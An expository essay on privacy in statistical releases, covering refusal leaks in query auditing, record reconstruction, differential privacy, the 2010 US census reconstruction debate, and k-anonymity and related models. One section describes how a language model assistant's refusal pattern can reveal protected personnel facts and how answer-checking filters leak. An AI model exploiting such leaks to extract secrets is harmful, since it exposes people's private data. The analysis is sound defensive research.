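A refusal can itself reveal private information. Suppose an auditor reports how many patients in a group of 50 have a diagnosis, but refuses if all 50 have the same status. A refusal then means that either all of them have the diagnosis or none does, and if the diagnosis is uncommon, the user can be almost certain that none does. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* (2006), reports that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

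Refusals can also make later answers dangerous. Another of Nissim's examples has three values between 0 and 100, and an auditor that refuses queries that would let a user narrow a value to a range one unit wide. The user asks for the sum of the first two values and is refused. Both must therefore be below 1 or both above 99, since no other sums would narrow them so far. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and learns that it is 50. That answer would be harmless on its own, but it rules out a second value above 99, so the first two must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that logs its answers but not its refusals would miss this.

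### Decisions that a user could predict

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's solution was to make the auditor simulatable, meaning that it decides whether to refuse using only the earlier queries, the answers it has already given and the wording of the new query. It does not use the stored data or the answer to the new query. The user has the same information as the auditor, so a user who knows the auditor's rule can work out in advance whether it will refuse, and they learn nothing from the refusal.

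In the example with five values, the simulatable auditor checks every possible maximum for the first four. A maximum above 10 is impossible, 10 would be safe, and anything lower would expose the fifth value. Because at least one possible answer is unsafe, the auditor refuses the query even if the true answer is 10.

The guarantee is convincing because it doesn't depend on keeping the auditor's rule secret. Machanavajjhala's lecture opens with Claude Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the system, and the earlier auditors were safe only against users who didn't know their rules. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's test for sums was already simulatable, because it depends only on who is in each group. The guarantee covers only what the refusals reveal, so the auditor still needs a sound test for the answers it releases.

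Simulatable auditors provide this protection by refusing more often. If each of the five people is equally likely to have the largest value, the true maximum of the first four is 10 in four cases out of five. An auditor that looked at the answer would have released it in those cases, so 80% of the simulatable auditor's refusals protect nobody directly and serve only to keep the other 20% from standing out. That share is larger when the dangerous answer is rare, as with the three values that add up to 15. For yes/no data, a strict simulatable auditor would refuse even the first count. It would do so for 50 patients who each have a 10% chance of the diagnosis, although the count would be zero only about once in 200 times.

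Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also proposed a softer standard, which compares a user's beliefs before and after an answer. An answer is acceptable if it doesn't greatly change the probability that someone's value lies in a given small range. The auditor can then estimate how likely a harmful answer is, given the answers already released, and take a small risk instead of refusing everything. This makes the method much more usable for sums, but the auditor has to make assumptions about what the user believed at the start, and the calculated probabilities will be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

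*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead describes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and considers it alongside the released answers when deciding whether to answer the next query. It handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics, but has to solve a series of optimisation problems to do so.

The same kind of leak can occur when a data holder publishes a table and refuses nothing. In another of Machanavajjhala's examples, six people belong to category q1 or q2, and a program must keep readers from concluding that anyone is more likely than not to have cancer. The program does this by replacing the category with a vague label in as few records as it can. The published table gives the vague label to four people, two of whom have cancer, and lists the other two as q2 without cancer. A reader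 who knows how the program works can deduce that exactly two people are in q1, because with one or three it could have relabeled fewer records. The program wouldn't have needed to relabel any records unless both people in q1 had cancer, so the reader learns that they do, although from the table alone their chance seems to be one half.

### Refusing and lying

Two decades earlier, researchers working on databases of logical statements had studied how refusals can reveal information. In *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983), George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet asked which rules for refusing remain safe when a user knows what kind of information the system is protecting. This work developed into controlled query evaluation, in which the system keeps a list of statements that a user must not be able to infer and a log of what the user already knows, and checks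 each new answer against both.

Suppose the protected statement is that Mr X has schizophrenia, but the system is allowed to reveal that he doesn't. If it answers "no" when he doesn't have it and refuses to answer when he does, the refusal reveals that he has it. The system must therefore refuse whenever either a "yes" or a "no" would let the user infer a protected statement, regardless of which answer is correct. This is the principle of simulatable auditing applied to logic.

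The system could also lie. If it says "no" whether or not Mr X has schizophrenia, a user who knows the rule learns nothing. Military databases use such lies, known as cover stories. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared lying with refusal in the early 2000s and found that lying creates its own problem when there is more than one secret.

Suppose the system is also protecting the statement that Mr X has bipolar disorder. A user asks whether he has at least one of the two conditions, and the system truthfully answers "yes", which doesn't establish either one. The user then asks whether he has schizophrenia. Answering "yes" would reveal that secret, but answering "no" would let the user infer that he has bipolar disorder. A system that can lie but not refuse must therefore deny from the start that he has either condition.

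A system that can both lie and refuse can protect secrets more easily. It gives the true answer if that is safe, lies if only the true answer would do harm, and refuses if both answers would. The user can tell from the log that both answers to the question about schizophrenia would be harmful, so the refusal is predictable and reveals nothing.

In theory, this combination lets the system answer more questions than either method alone, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital. If the system would answer "no" for every patient, that answer is useless to an honest user who knows the rule, and a doctor who doesn't know it may act on a falsehood. A user who can check some answers elsewhere may also detect a lie, which then points to a secret. With a refusal, people at least know they haven't had an answer.

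### Other users, prior knowledge and new data

All these auditors need a complete log. Suppose one user asks for x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ in the three-person database, and a colleague asks for x₁ + x₃. If each user has a separate log, the auditor answers all three queries, and the two users can combine the answers to work out all three salaries. A shared log prevents this, but then one user's queries can cause the auditor to refuse later queries from everyone else. A shared log also weakens the argument for simulatable auditing. The colleague cannot predict a decision that depends on answers they haven't seen, so a refusal may reveal something about those answers.

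Even a single user can subtract their own salary from a total, as Jones and Irons could. If the system identifies the user as person 2, the auditor can add her salary to the log as a row with a single 1 in it and refuse to give her x₁ + x₂. It can't do this for a salary that someone told her about in conversation.

Records also change. If the three people earn 60 in total and the total rises to 85 when a fourth joins, anyone who asks before and after learns that the newcomer earns 25. An auditor can catch this by giving the newcomer a separate column and keeping the old query in the log. Pay rises are harder to handle. If person 2's salary goes up, the auditor can treat the new figure as a separate unknown, but this ignores that it is probably a little higher than the old one. If the auditor treats it as the same unknown, the old and new equations contradict each other. Sometimes a change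 makes more answers safe. If someone with an unrelated salary had replaced person 3, the auditor could have released the total for that person and person 1, because the three equations would then have had four unknowns.

### Models that refuse

A language model's refusals can also reveal the secrets it has access to. Suppose a hospital gives its staff an assistant that can read personnel files, with instructions not to reveal disciplinary findings. When staff ask whether a colleague has a finding, if the assistant says "no" for people with clean records and declines to answer about anyone else, its refusals identify the people with findings. The safer rule is to decline the question for everybody. As with simulatable auditing, this withholds harmless answers, including ones that employees with clean records would have been happy to see released.

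What a refusal reveals also depends on what information the developer lets the refusal rule use. A filter that uses only the question and the conversation so far can satisfy the condition for a simulatable auditor, provided that the filter itself contains none of the secrets. A filter that checks the model's draft answer and blocks it if it contains something sensitive has the same problem as the auditor that looked at the maximum first. This problem is harder to rule out when the model itself decides whether to refuse, because training adjusts the parameters that produce refusals together with those that hold the facts, and nobody can simply inspect them to confirm that the refusals don't depend on the facts.

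A refusal reveals the most when a question has only a few possible answers, because ruling out one or two may leave only the true one. A refusal to give instructions for a dangerous procedure reveals little more than that the topic is restricted, which the developer may have already announced. Leaks through refusals are therefore a more serious concern for personal facts than for technical knowledge.

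For technical knowledge, the greater concern is that several acceptable answers may combine into an unacceptable one. A developer who checks each answer separately repeats the mistake of the size rule. Checking the whole conversation is better and can catch combinations the developer has anticipated, but it cannot offer the kind of guarantee that Chin and Ozsoyoglu's test gives for sums. That test works because each answer is an exact equation about a known list of people. The implications of a model's answers are often only probable and depend on what the reader already knows. Even for exact counts of yes/no facts, no known fast method can do a complete check in every case.

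Keeping a complete log is also difficult, because people start new conversations, share what they have learned, and look things up elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer has no log of those queries to audit.

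## Reconstructing records from many published statistics

Reconstruction recovers many records together by finding data that fit everything a data holder has published, whereas a tracker recovers one record at a time, for a person the user chooses. Someone attempting reconstruction may never submit a query or have a particular person in mind. Each published count gives an equation that the underlying records must satisfy, and each new equation tends to rule out some of the data sets that could have produced the tables.

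In the auditing example, three answers are enough to determine which of the four patients have the diagnosis. Before any answers, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign it. The answer w + x + y = 1 leaves six of them, adding y + z = 1 leaves three, and adding x + z = 1 leaves one.

Those answers were exact, but published figures often contain errors from rounding, sampling or deliberate noise, so a reconstruction may have to use approximate equations.

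### How much error an attacker can tolerate

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, treated a database as a list of n yes/no values, one per person. A query can select any subset of the people, and the system returns the number of "yes" values in that subset with an error of at most E.

An attacker with unlimited time asks about all 2ⁿ subsets, then goes through all 2ⁿ possible databases and discards any whose count for some subset is more than E away from the answer. The true database survives, and any other survivor must be close to it. One of the queries covered exactly the people whom a survivor wrongly lists as "no". The survivor's count for that subset is zero, and the true count is the number of people in it. Both counts are within E of the answer, so the subset contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to people wrongly listed as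 "yes", so a survivor contains at most 4E mistakes. For 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, that is at most 40 mistakes. If E grows more slowly than n, the fraction of the database that this attacker gets wrong shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Nobody could ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, so Dinur and Nissim also gave an attack that runs in a realistic amount of time, using linear programming.

1. Ask about roughly n × (log n)² groups, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether to include them in each group.
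2. Give each person an unknown value between 0 and 1. For each answer a, require the values in that group to add up to something between a − E and a + E.
3. Use linear programming to find any set of values that meets all these requirements. One must exist, because the true data meet them.
4. Round each value to 0 or 1.

The attack is fast because it allows fractions until the last step. Requiring zeros and ones throughout would create the same kind of problem that makes auditing yes/no data so hard.

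This attack provably works whenever E grows more slowly than √n. For any chosen error rate, such as 1%, the attacker's error rate is lower once n is large enough, with a negligible chance of failure.

Small errors in the answers don't prevent reconstruction. Suppose there are 10,000 people, every answer is within 1 of the truth, and a candidate database contains 100 mistakes. A random group includes about half of the people the candidate gets wrong. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but rarely completely, so even with 50 in each direction, the candidate's count is typically off by about 5. It can fit the answer only if it is off by at most 2, which happens no more than 38% of the time. The chance that it fits all the answers to 3,000 questions is less than 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰. There are only about 10²⁴² candidates with 100 mistakes, so almost certainly none fits every answer. Candidates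 with more mistakes are more numerous, but each is less likely to fit a given answer. The proof for fractional values uses the same idea.

For a fixed percentage of mistakes, the typical discrepancy grows in proportion to √n, which explains the threshold. Dinur and Nissim showed that this threshold is nearly the best possible, because noise only slightly larger than √n can protect randomly generated data against attackers with realistic computing power.

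Even larger errors may not protect the records if the system draws a new one for each answer. Denning's sampling gives an error of about 18 people in a group of 5,000. If a system adds independent errors of that size, an attacker can use least squares to find the values that best fit all the answers. Answers for about 31,000 random groups would be enough to classify roughly 98% of 10,000 people correctly. The noise therefore has to grow with the number of questions the system answers.

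### Limiting one person's influence

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a standard that takes account of this accumulation. Suppose a procedure M takes a database and produces a publication, with some randomness along the way. It satisfies differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible publications. The number ε, which the data holder chooses, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

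*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper, describes the basic method of calculating the true answer and adding random noise. The noise must be large enough to mask the biggest change that one person could make to the answer, which is 1 for a count. It is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. For a count, the average size of the error is 1/ε.

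A whole-number version is easier to follow. Suppose e^ε = 2, so ε is about 0.69. The system leaves the true count unchanged with probability 1/3, adds or subtracts 1 with probability 1/6 each, adds or subtracts 2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving each time. Suppose a researcher knows the diagnosis of everyone in a hospital except Mr X, and 20 of the other patients have schizophrenia. The true count is then 20 if Mr X doesn't have it and 21 if he does.

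| Published count | Probability if the true count is 20 | Probability if the true count is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 21 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 22 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Whatever the hospital publishes, one explanation is exactly twice as likely as the other. If the researcher began with a 50% belief that Mr X has schizophrenia, they end with either 67% or 33%, and no further calculation on the published figure can take them beyond that. The limit holds despite everything they know about the other patients, which no overlap limit or audit log could promise. (It doesn't stop them from learning things about Mr X that the data would show without his record.)

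If the hospital publishes the same count again with fresh noise, the factors multiply. Two releases can shift the odds by a factor of 4, which would raise the researcher's belief from 50% to 80%. Ten can shift them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and raise it to 99.9%. In terms of ε, the values add up, so releases with ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ together satisfy the definition with

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

A data holder can therefore fix a total ε and divide it among the counts it publishes. To keep the overall factor at 2 across ten counts, the holder gives each count a tenth of the original ε, which raises the average error from about 1.3 people to about 14.

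This sum is a worst case. If the data holder accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, the noise only needs to grow roughly with the square root of the number of counts. For n counts about n people, the noise is then about √n, the same order as Dinur and Nissim's threshold. Counts for separate groups, such as different neighbourhoods, use less of the budget because each person's record affects only one or two of them.

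### The 2010 US census

In Dinur and Nissim's attack, users can ask about any group, whereas a census office publishes fixed tables. The review *Anonymization* identifies only one documented success with this kind of reconstruction on real published statistics, by the US Census Bureau on its own 2010 tables. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They did the work as Bureau employees or contractors, but the paper presents their own views.

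The 2010 US census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which had only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households' records between areas so that readers couldn't be sure where a record belonged. It still considered the swapped file too sensitive to release in full, so it gave researchers only a 10% sample of the records, altered further and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The tables had no such limits, because statisticians assumed that totals reveal less than individual records.

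Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent figures for populated areas. They tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the census, whether someone is Hispanic). The block tables distinguish two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of races and two ethnicities, so there are 2 × 38 × 63 × 2 = 9,576 possible types of resident. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type, and every figure in the block tables is a sum of some of these numbers. The team used commercial software to search for whole numbers that fitted all the tables. Tables for larger areas helped to narrow down exact ages. The team kept the first solution the software found for each area.

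One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Among the published facts are these:

- Four residents are White, 12 are Black and none is Hispanic.
- One man is aged 67 to 69.
- The White residents are a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74.

The man aged 67 to 69 must therefore be White and non-Hispanic. Someone who knew only his address, sex and age, and guessed the most common race in the block, would be wrong. The remaining tables determine the other 15 records in the same way, so only one set of 16 records fits the tables.

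For each block, the team also calculated the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. The share was zero in 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, which means those blocks have only one solution. Nationally, a reconstruction that fits the tables can differ from the swapped file in at most 20.1% of its records, with age recorded in the 38 groups. Leaving out two tables on race reduced the number of people in single-solution blocks to 83 million. These calculations use only published data, so an outsider could identify the single-solution blocks.

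The Bureau's staff could also compare the results with people's actual census responses.

| File compared with the responses | Matches using exact age | Matches using age group |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Reconstruction | 46.6% | 91.9% |

These records have no names, so to simulate re-identification, the team linked them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages, and copied the reconstructed race and ethnicity onto each linked person. Using commercial lists that the Bureau had bought around 2010, the team made 166.1 million links, of which 68.5 million were correct. Using a list with the accurate details people had given in the census, it made 267.8 million links, of which 208.5 million were correct.

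### Are the records accurate?

The dispute began with earlier versions of these results. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the Bureau's 2018 experiment matched 46.48% of the population exactly, and 70.98% if ages could be off by a year. The article calls these matches re-identifications, but the records had no names. Steven Ruggles, a population historian at the University of Minnesota, objected that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. He wrote that a private investigator who realised this would give up "the pointless exercise".

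In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the Bureau's tables and that each leads to different identities. The Bureau had used only one of them when it claimed that it could re-identify 179 million people with accurate outside data. Muralidhar considers such claims easy to refute unless only one reconstruction fits the tables or most reconstructions agree on people's identities.

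Abowd and colleagues reply by calculating how much the possible reconstructions can differ. All of them agree about 97 million people if age means age group, which answers Muralidhar's objection for those people. His objection still applies to exact ages above 21, which the block tables don't give, and to race and ethnicity in blocks where the reconstructions differ. The 91.9% match rate also makes the reconstruction look more impressive than it is, because two of the tables directly list how many males and females in each block belong to each of the 38 age groups. Only race and ethnicity are left to work out.

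Also, a unique solution is certain to match the swapped file, but it may not match people's real responses. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 26% of the swapped file's records don't match a real response from the block. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, has only one resident, and the tables show a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. Anyone can see this without a computer, but they can't tell whether he really lived there or swapping put his record there. Small blocks are the easiest to reconstruct, and swapping also changed them the most.

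### Do they beat guessing?

People in the same block often have the same race and ethnicity, so many reconstructed records could be right without revealing anything personal. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the original experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated random records and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau reported. Paul Francis's *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) made a similar point by predicting that everyone belonged to their block's majority race. He called this a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau publishes block statistics so that people can learn such things.

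Abowd and colleagues object to how Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches. If a block has one man aged 40 and a simulation generates three, only one of the three should count. But they also added the missing control group, and its results largely support the critics on the national figures. The table shows how often each method gave a linked person the right race and ethnicity. The minority group consists of people who live in a block with a single solution, are the only person there of their sex and age group, and have a different race or ethnicity from the most common one in the block.

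| Method | Everyone, commercial lists | Everyone, accurate list | Minority group, commercial lists | Minority group, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the most common in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Across the whole population, the reconstruction does worse than guessing when linked to commercial lists and barely better when linked to an accurate list. The total of 68 million correct links is therefore not evidence of a breach by itself. For the minority group, though, the reconstruction nearly always succeeds, while guessing nearly always fails. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident, whose answer the tables reveal because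 it was included in them.

With the accurate list, the 95% covers only the 2.4 million people whom the team could link to a reconstructed record, out of about 3.4 million in the minority group. The team was right about 2.3 million, or 68% of the whole group. The figure for commercial lists covers only people whom those lists placed in the right block, and an outsider wouldn't know which people those were. An outsider also couldn't select the minority group as the team did, because the team used the true responses to decide who belonged to it. Someone acting on every minority record in the reconstruction would also encounter records that swapping had moved there, and the 95% leaves out their mistakes about people who actually belong to the majority. The experiment is strong evidence that the tables exposed individual answers, but it is a poor guide to how often a real attacker would be right.

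When a block has more than one solution, an attacker still needs a way to decide which records to trust. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that starts with random data and adjusts them until they fit the published statistics as well as possible. It repeats this from many different starting points and ranks records by how many of the solutions they appear in. In tests on census data, the highest-ranked records were much more likely to be real than records chosen using only knowledge of the wider population. This answers Muralidhar better than a single reconstruction does, because it uses the differences between solutions to judge which records to believe. It also weakens Ruggles's point about the private investigator, who could pursue only the highest-ranked records.

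### Does a match harm anyone?

In their history of census privacy, *It's None of Their Damn Business*, Ruggles and Diana Magnuson point out that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have used census data to reveal an identified person's answers. They say the protections in force from 1970 to 2010 worked extremely well by the standard of the time, which was that an outsider shouldn't be able to tell for certain who gave a particular response. The information at stake in the experiment was also fairly mild, since race and ethnicity are often visible to neighbours and some commercial databases already included estimates of them.

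Abowd and colleagues reply that they chose race and ethnicity only as an example. They suggest that a similar attack might reveal whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had an adopted child, was an older person living alone or lived with more people than the lease allowed. These would be more serious disclosures, but they didn't reconstruct households, so they haven't shown how accurate such an attack would be. They also argue that the legal case doesn't depend on evidence of harm. The Bureau has consistently held that publishing the individual records would be illegal, and in their view the same objection applies to tables that are equivalent to those records.

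The legal argument seems stronger than the argument from harm, at least for blocks with a single solution. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, since anyone can download the tables and run the calculation without the Bureau finding out. But it suggests that people who want to harm someone usually have easier ways to learn about them.

Lost trust would be a different kind of harm, because it could reduce participation. The Los Angeles Times' *A quarter of California voters unsure they will respond* (2026) describes a poll in which 43% of the state's registered voters had little or no confidence that their household's answers would stay private. The poll's co-director linked people's worries to immigration enforcement and the debate over counting noncitizens, neither of which involves reconstruction.

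### From noise to coarser tables

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with differentially private noise. Abowd and colleagues tested the new system by applying it to the 2010 responses. The share of reconstructed records that matched a real response, with age compared by group, fell from 91.9% to 36.6%. For the minority group, the attack's accuracy fell from 95% to about 22%, little better than guessing in proportion to the block's composition. Swapping 5% of households left the attack's accuracy at 97%. Even swapping half of them left it at about 78%, and made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did.

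The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results might suggest. For the 2020 redistricting tables on people, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau chose a total ε of 17.14. That allows one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 28 million. So the evidence that the noise protected people is mainly that this particular attack failed, and a better attack might reveal more.

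The Bureau can no longer use this method for new statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, prohibits the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. It makes coarsening (rounding figures, combining groups or giving ranges) the preferred method and allows the Bureau to withhold values only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. According to the same document, the order responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

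Some Republicans had also claimed that the noise shifted congressional seats towards Democrats, but the state totals that determine the number of seats contained no noise. Although Ruggles had long opposed the Bureau's approach, he said in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that ending differential privacy would have no political effect.

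The ban will mainly limit detailed local data. Bureau officials acknowledged at a conference that they would have to stop publishing some data sets (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, said the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable (Montana Public Radio, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). His team had already tried the withholding rules from the 1980 census on the 2010 tables. The rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables, and guaranteeing protection would have required withholding even more.

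Coarser tables aren't necessarily safe either. A count rounded to the nearest ten is off by at most 5, and Dinur and Nissim's theorems apply to any error within a known limit, whether from rounding or random noise. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, told Talking Points Memo that outsiders can often undo coarsening and suppression. Combining groups can still protect records if it leaves few enough equations, which is why it removes so much detail.

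By late 2026, the Census Bureau still hadn't decided how it would protect the 2030 census. Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* cites internal drafts in which the Bureau plans to stop asking about race and ethnicity. That would remove answers that Abowd and colleagues reconstructed, along with evidence that civil rights groups use to challenge voting districts. A new administration could also revoke the ban on noise before the count. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for public comment in mid-2027. If these include detailed tables, outsiders will be able to test how many blocks have only one solution, because the calculation requires no confidential data.

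## Attribute inference and what counts as a disclosure

The dispute over the 2010 census was partly about what counts as a disclosure. Both sides could accept the same match rates and still disagree about whether anyone had lost privacy.

### Identity, membership and attributes

Suppose a hospital publishes its patient records without names. Working out which record belongs to a patient called Bob is identity disclosure, and learning his diagnosis is attribute disclosure. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a US federal report, also lists inferential disclosure, which is close to Dalenius's broad definition and can affect people who were never in the hospital. *A Summary of Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in the Local Setting* (2023) notes that work on protecting individual records usually leaves out inferential disclosure.

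Machine learning researchers have added membership disclosure, in which someone learns that Bob's data were in the collection. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that this is weaker than other kinds of disclosure, because it doesn't link a record to Bob or give the value of any attribute. But if everyone in the collection has the same disease, learning that Bob is in the collection reveals that he has the disease.

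Knowing that someone is in a national census reveals nothing about them, since everyone is supposed to be in it. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) makes this point and explains that membership disclosure became a popular idea only recently because membership inference is often the only plausible attack on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect. The paper considers attribute disclosure arguably the most serious kind, and counts identification and membership as losses of privacy only when they lead to attribute disclosure. This ordering seems sensible, since few people would mind a stranger finding their row in a table if the row contained nothing sensitive.

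### Four patients with one diagnosis

Deleting names does little to prevent identification. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues) cites an estimate that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code uniquely identify 87% of the US population. The Massachusetts voter list and a supposedly anonymous file of medical data on state employees both contained all three. Matching the two identified the medical records of the state's governor.

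Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a remedy. The data holder makes details such as age and postcode less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give an invented hospital table with k = 4, which looks like this when grouped.

| Records | Postcode begins | Age | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 130 | Under 30 | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
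| 5 to 8 | 1485 | 40 or over | Cancer (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| 9 to 12 | 130 | 30 to 39 | Cancer (4) |

Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to this hospital. She knows he is 31 and lives in postcode 13053, so his record must be one of the last four. She can't tell which one is his, but all four patients have cancer, so Bob does too. The table prevents identity disclosure but allows attribute disclosure.

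Chance alone can expose hundreds of people this way. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and three equally common conditions unrelated to age or postcode. The chance that all five people in a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. Machanavajjhala and colleagues calculate that about 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing the conditions of 740 people.

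A mixed group can also expose someone if the reader has outside knowledge. Alice's friend Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman, is in the first group, where two patients have heart disease and two have a viral infection. Alice believes that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people. She weights each condition by multiplying its number of patients by how common it is among people like Umeko, compared with everyone who could belong to the group. If heart disease is a tenth as common among people like Umeko and viral infections are about as common in both populations, the weights are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for heart disease and 2 × 1 = 2 for a viral infection. The probability that Umeko has a viral infection is therefore 2 / 2.2, or about 91%.

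### Requiring a mixture of diagnoses

Machanavajjhala and colleagues responded with ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The simplest version requires only ℓ different values, so a reader must rule out at least ℓ − 1 of them to be certain about someone, whatever outside knowledge they use. A stricter version limits how common the most frequent value may be. With one choice of settings, for example, no diagnosis may account for three-quarters or more of a group.

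*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that requiring at least two different values in each group can demand too much and protect too little. Its example is a table of 10,000 test results for a virus, of which 1% are positive. A group in which everyone tested negative reveals nothing embarrassing, but it fails the requirement. Each group needs at least one of the 100 positive results, so the table can have at most 100 groups, and the data holder has to make ages and postcodes very vague.

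A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results passes every version of the test for ℓ = 2, yet anyone known to be in it appears to have a 50% chance of being positive, up from 1%. In a group with 49 positive results and one negative, the chance is 98%. This group meets the simple requirement just as a group with one positive result and 49 negative ones does, because both contain two values.

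Different values can also disclose something about a person if they are similar. If three patients have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer respectively, a reader who knows that Bob is one of them learns that he has a stomach disease. If their salaries are 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 in a table where salaries run up to 11,000, the reader learns that his salary is low.

Li and colleagues proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. For numbers, they measure the difference as the average distance the group's values would have to move to match the overall distribution. The data holder sets a limit, t, on this distance. The whole table has nine salaries, one at each thousand from 3,000 to 11,000. The group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 has a distance of 3,000, while a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of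 about 1,333.

A small t makes the data less informative, because it hides how disease or salary varies with age and place. Li and colleagues accept this loss of information, since a reader who sees that relationship too clearly can infer people's attributes from it. But unlike Dalenius's definition, theirs doesn't limit what readers learn from the distribution in the table as a whole. In their view, anyone who releases a table intends to release that distribution, and a table that corrects a widespread mistake about the population is especially valuable.

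### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's ideal

Taken as a goal, Dalenius's 1977 definition means that a release should teach nobody anything new about any individual. The 1978 federal report had already rejected this goal as impractical, and Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, argued that it was impossible. Dwork and Smith (2009) recall that Dwork and her colleagues first tried to prove a guarantee of this kind, without knowing of Dalenius's paper, and failed.

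Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, set out the full argument. It has four premises.

1. The release is useful, so it tells readers something they could not have predicted.
2. Somebody has a secret that readers can't guess from the release alone.
3. The data holder does not control outside knowledge, so a reader may know something that connects the secret to the release.
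4. That piece of outside knowledge reveals almost nothing by itself.

A reader with the right outside knowledge can learn a secret from a release that they could not learn without it, which Dalenius's ideal forbids. In Dwork and Naor's example, a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. A reader already knows that Terry Gross, an American broadcaster, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height until the average is released, when the reader can work out her height exactly. She need not be Lithuanian or have a record in the database.

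Dwork and Naor show how to construct outside knowledge that satisfies the third and fourth premises for practically any useful release, so these premises don't depend on a lucky coincidence. Suppose a release will show whether average income in a town rose or fell, and a reader considers the two equally likely. An informant who knows the result in advance also knows whether Mr X has schizophrenia. The informant tells the reader only that the answers to "Did income rise?" and "Does Mr X have schizophrenia?" are the same. This alone doesn't change the reader's estimate of whether Mr X has schizophrenia, but if the release then shows that income rose, the reader knows that he does.

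Longer secrets need a less predictable release. In the simpler version of the proof, a secret of ℓ binary digits requires a release that a reader would guess correctly less than once in 2³ˡ attempts. For a secret with 1,024 possible values (ℓ = 10), that is about once in a billion attempts. Adding noise doesn't make the ideal achievable if the release still gets most facts right, because the informant can include an error-correcting code that lets the reader recover the same key from a slightly wrong answer.

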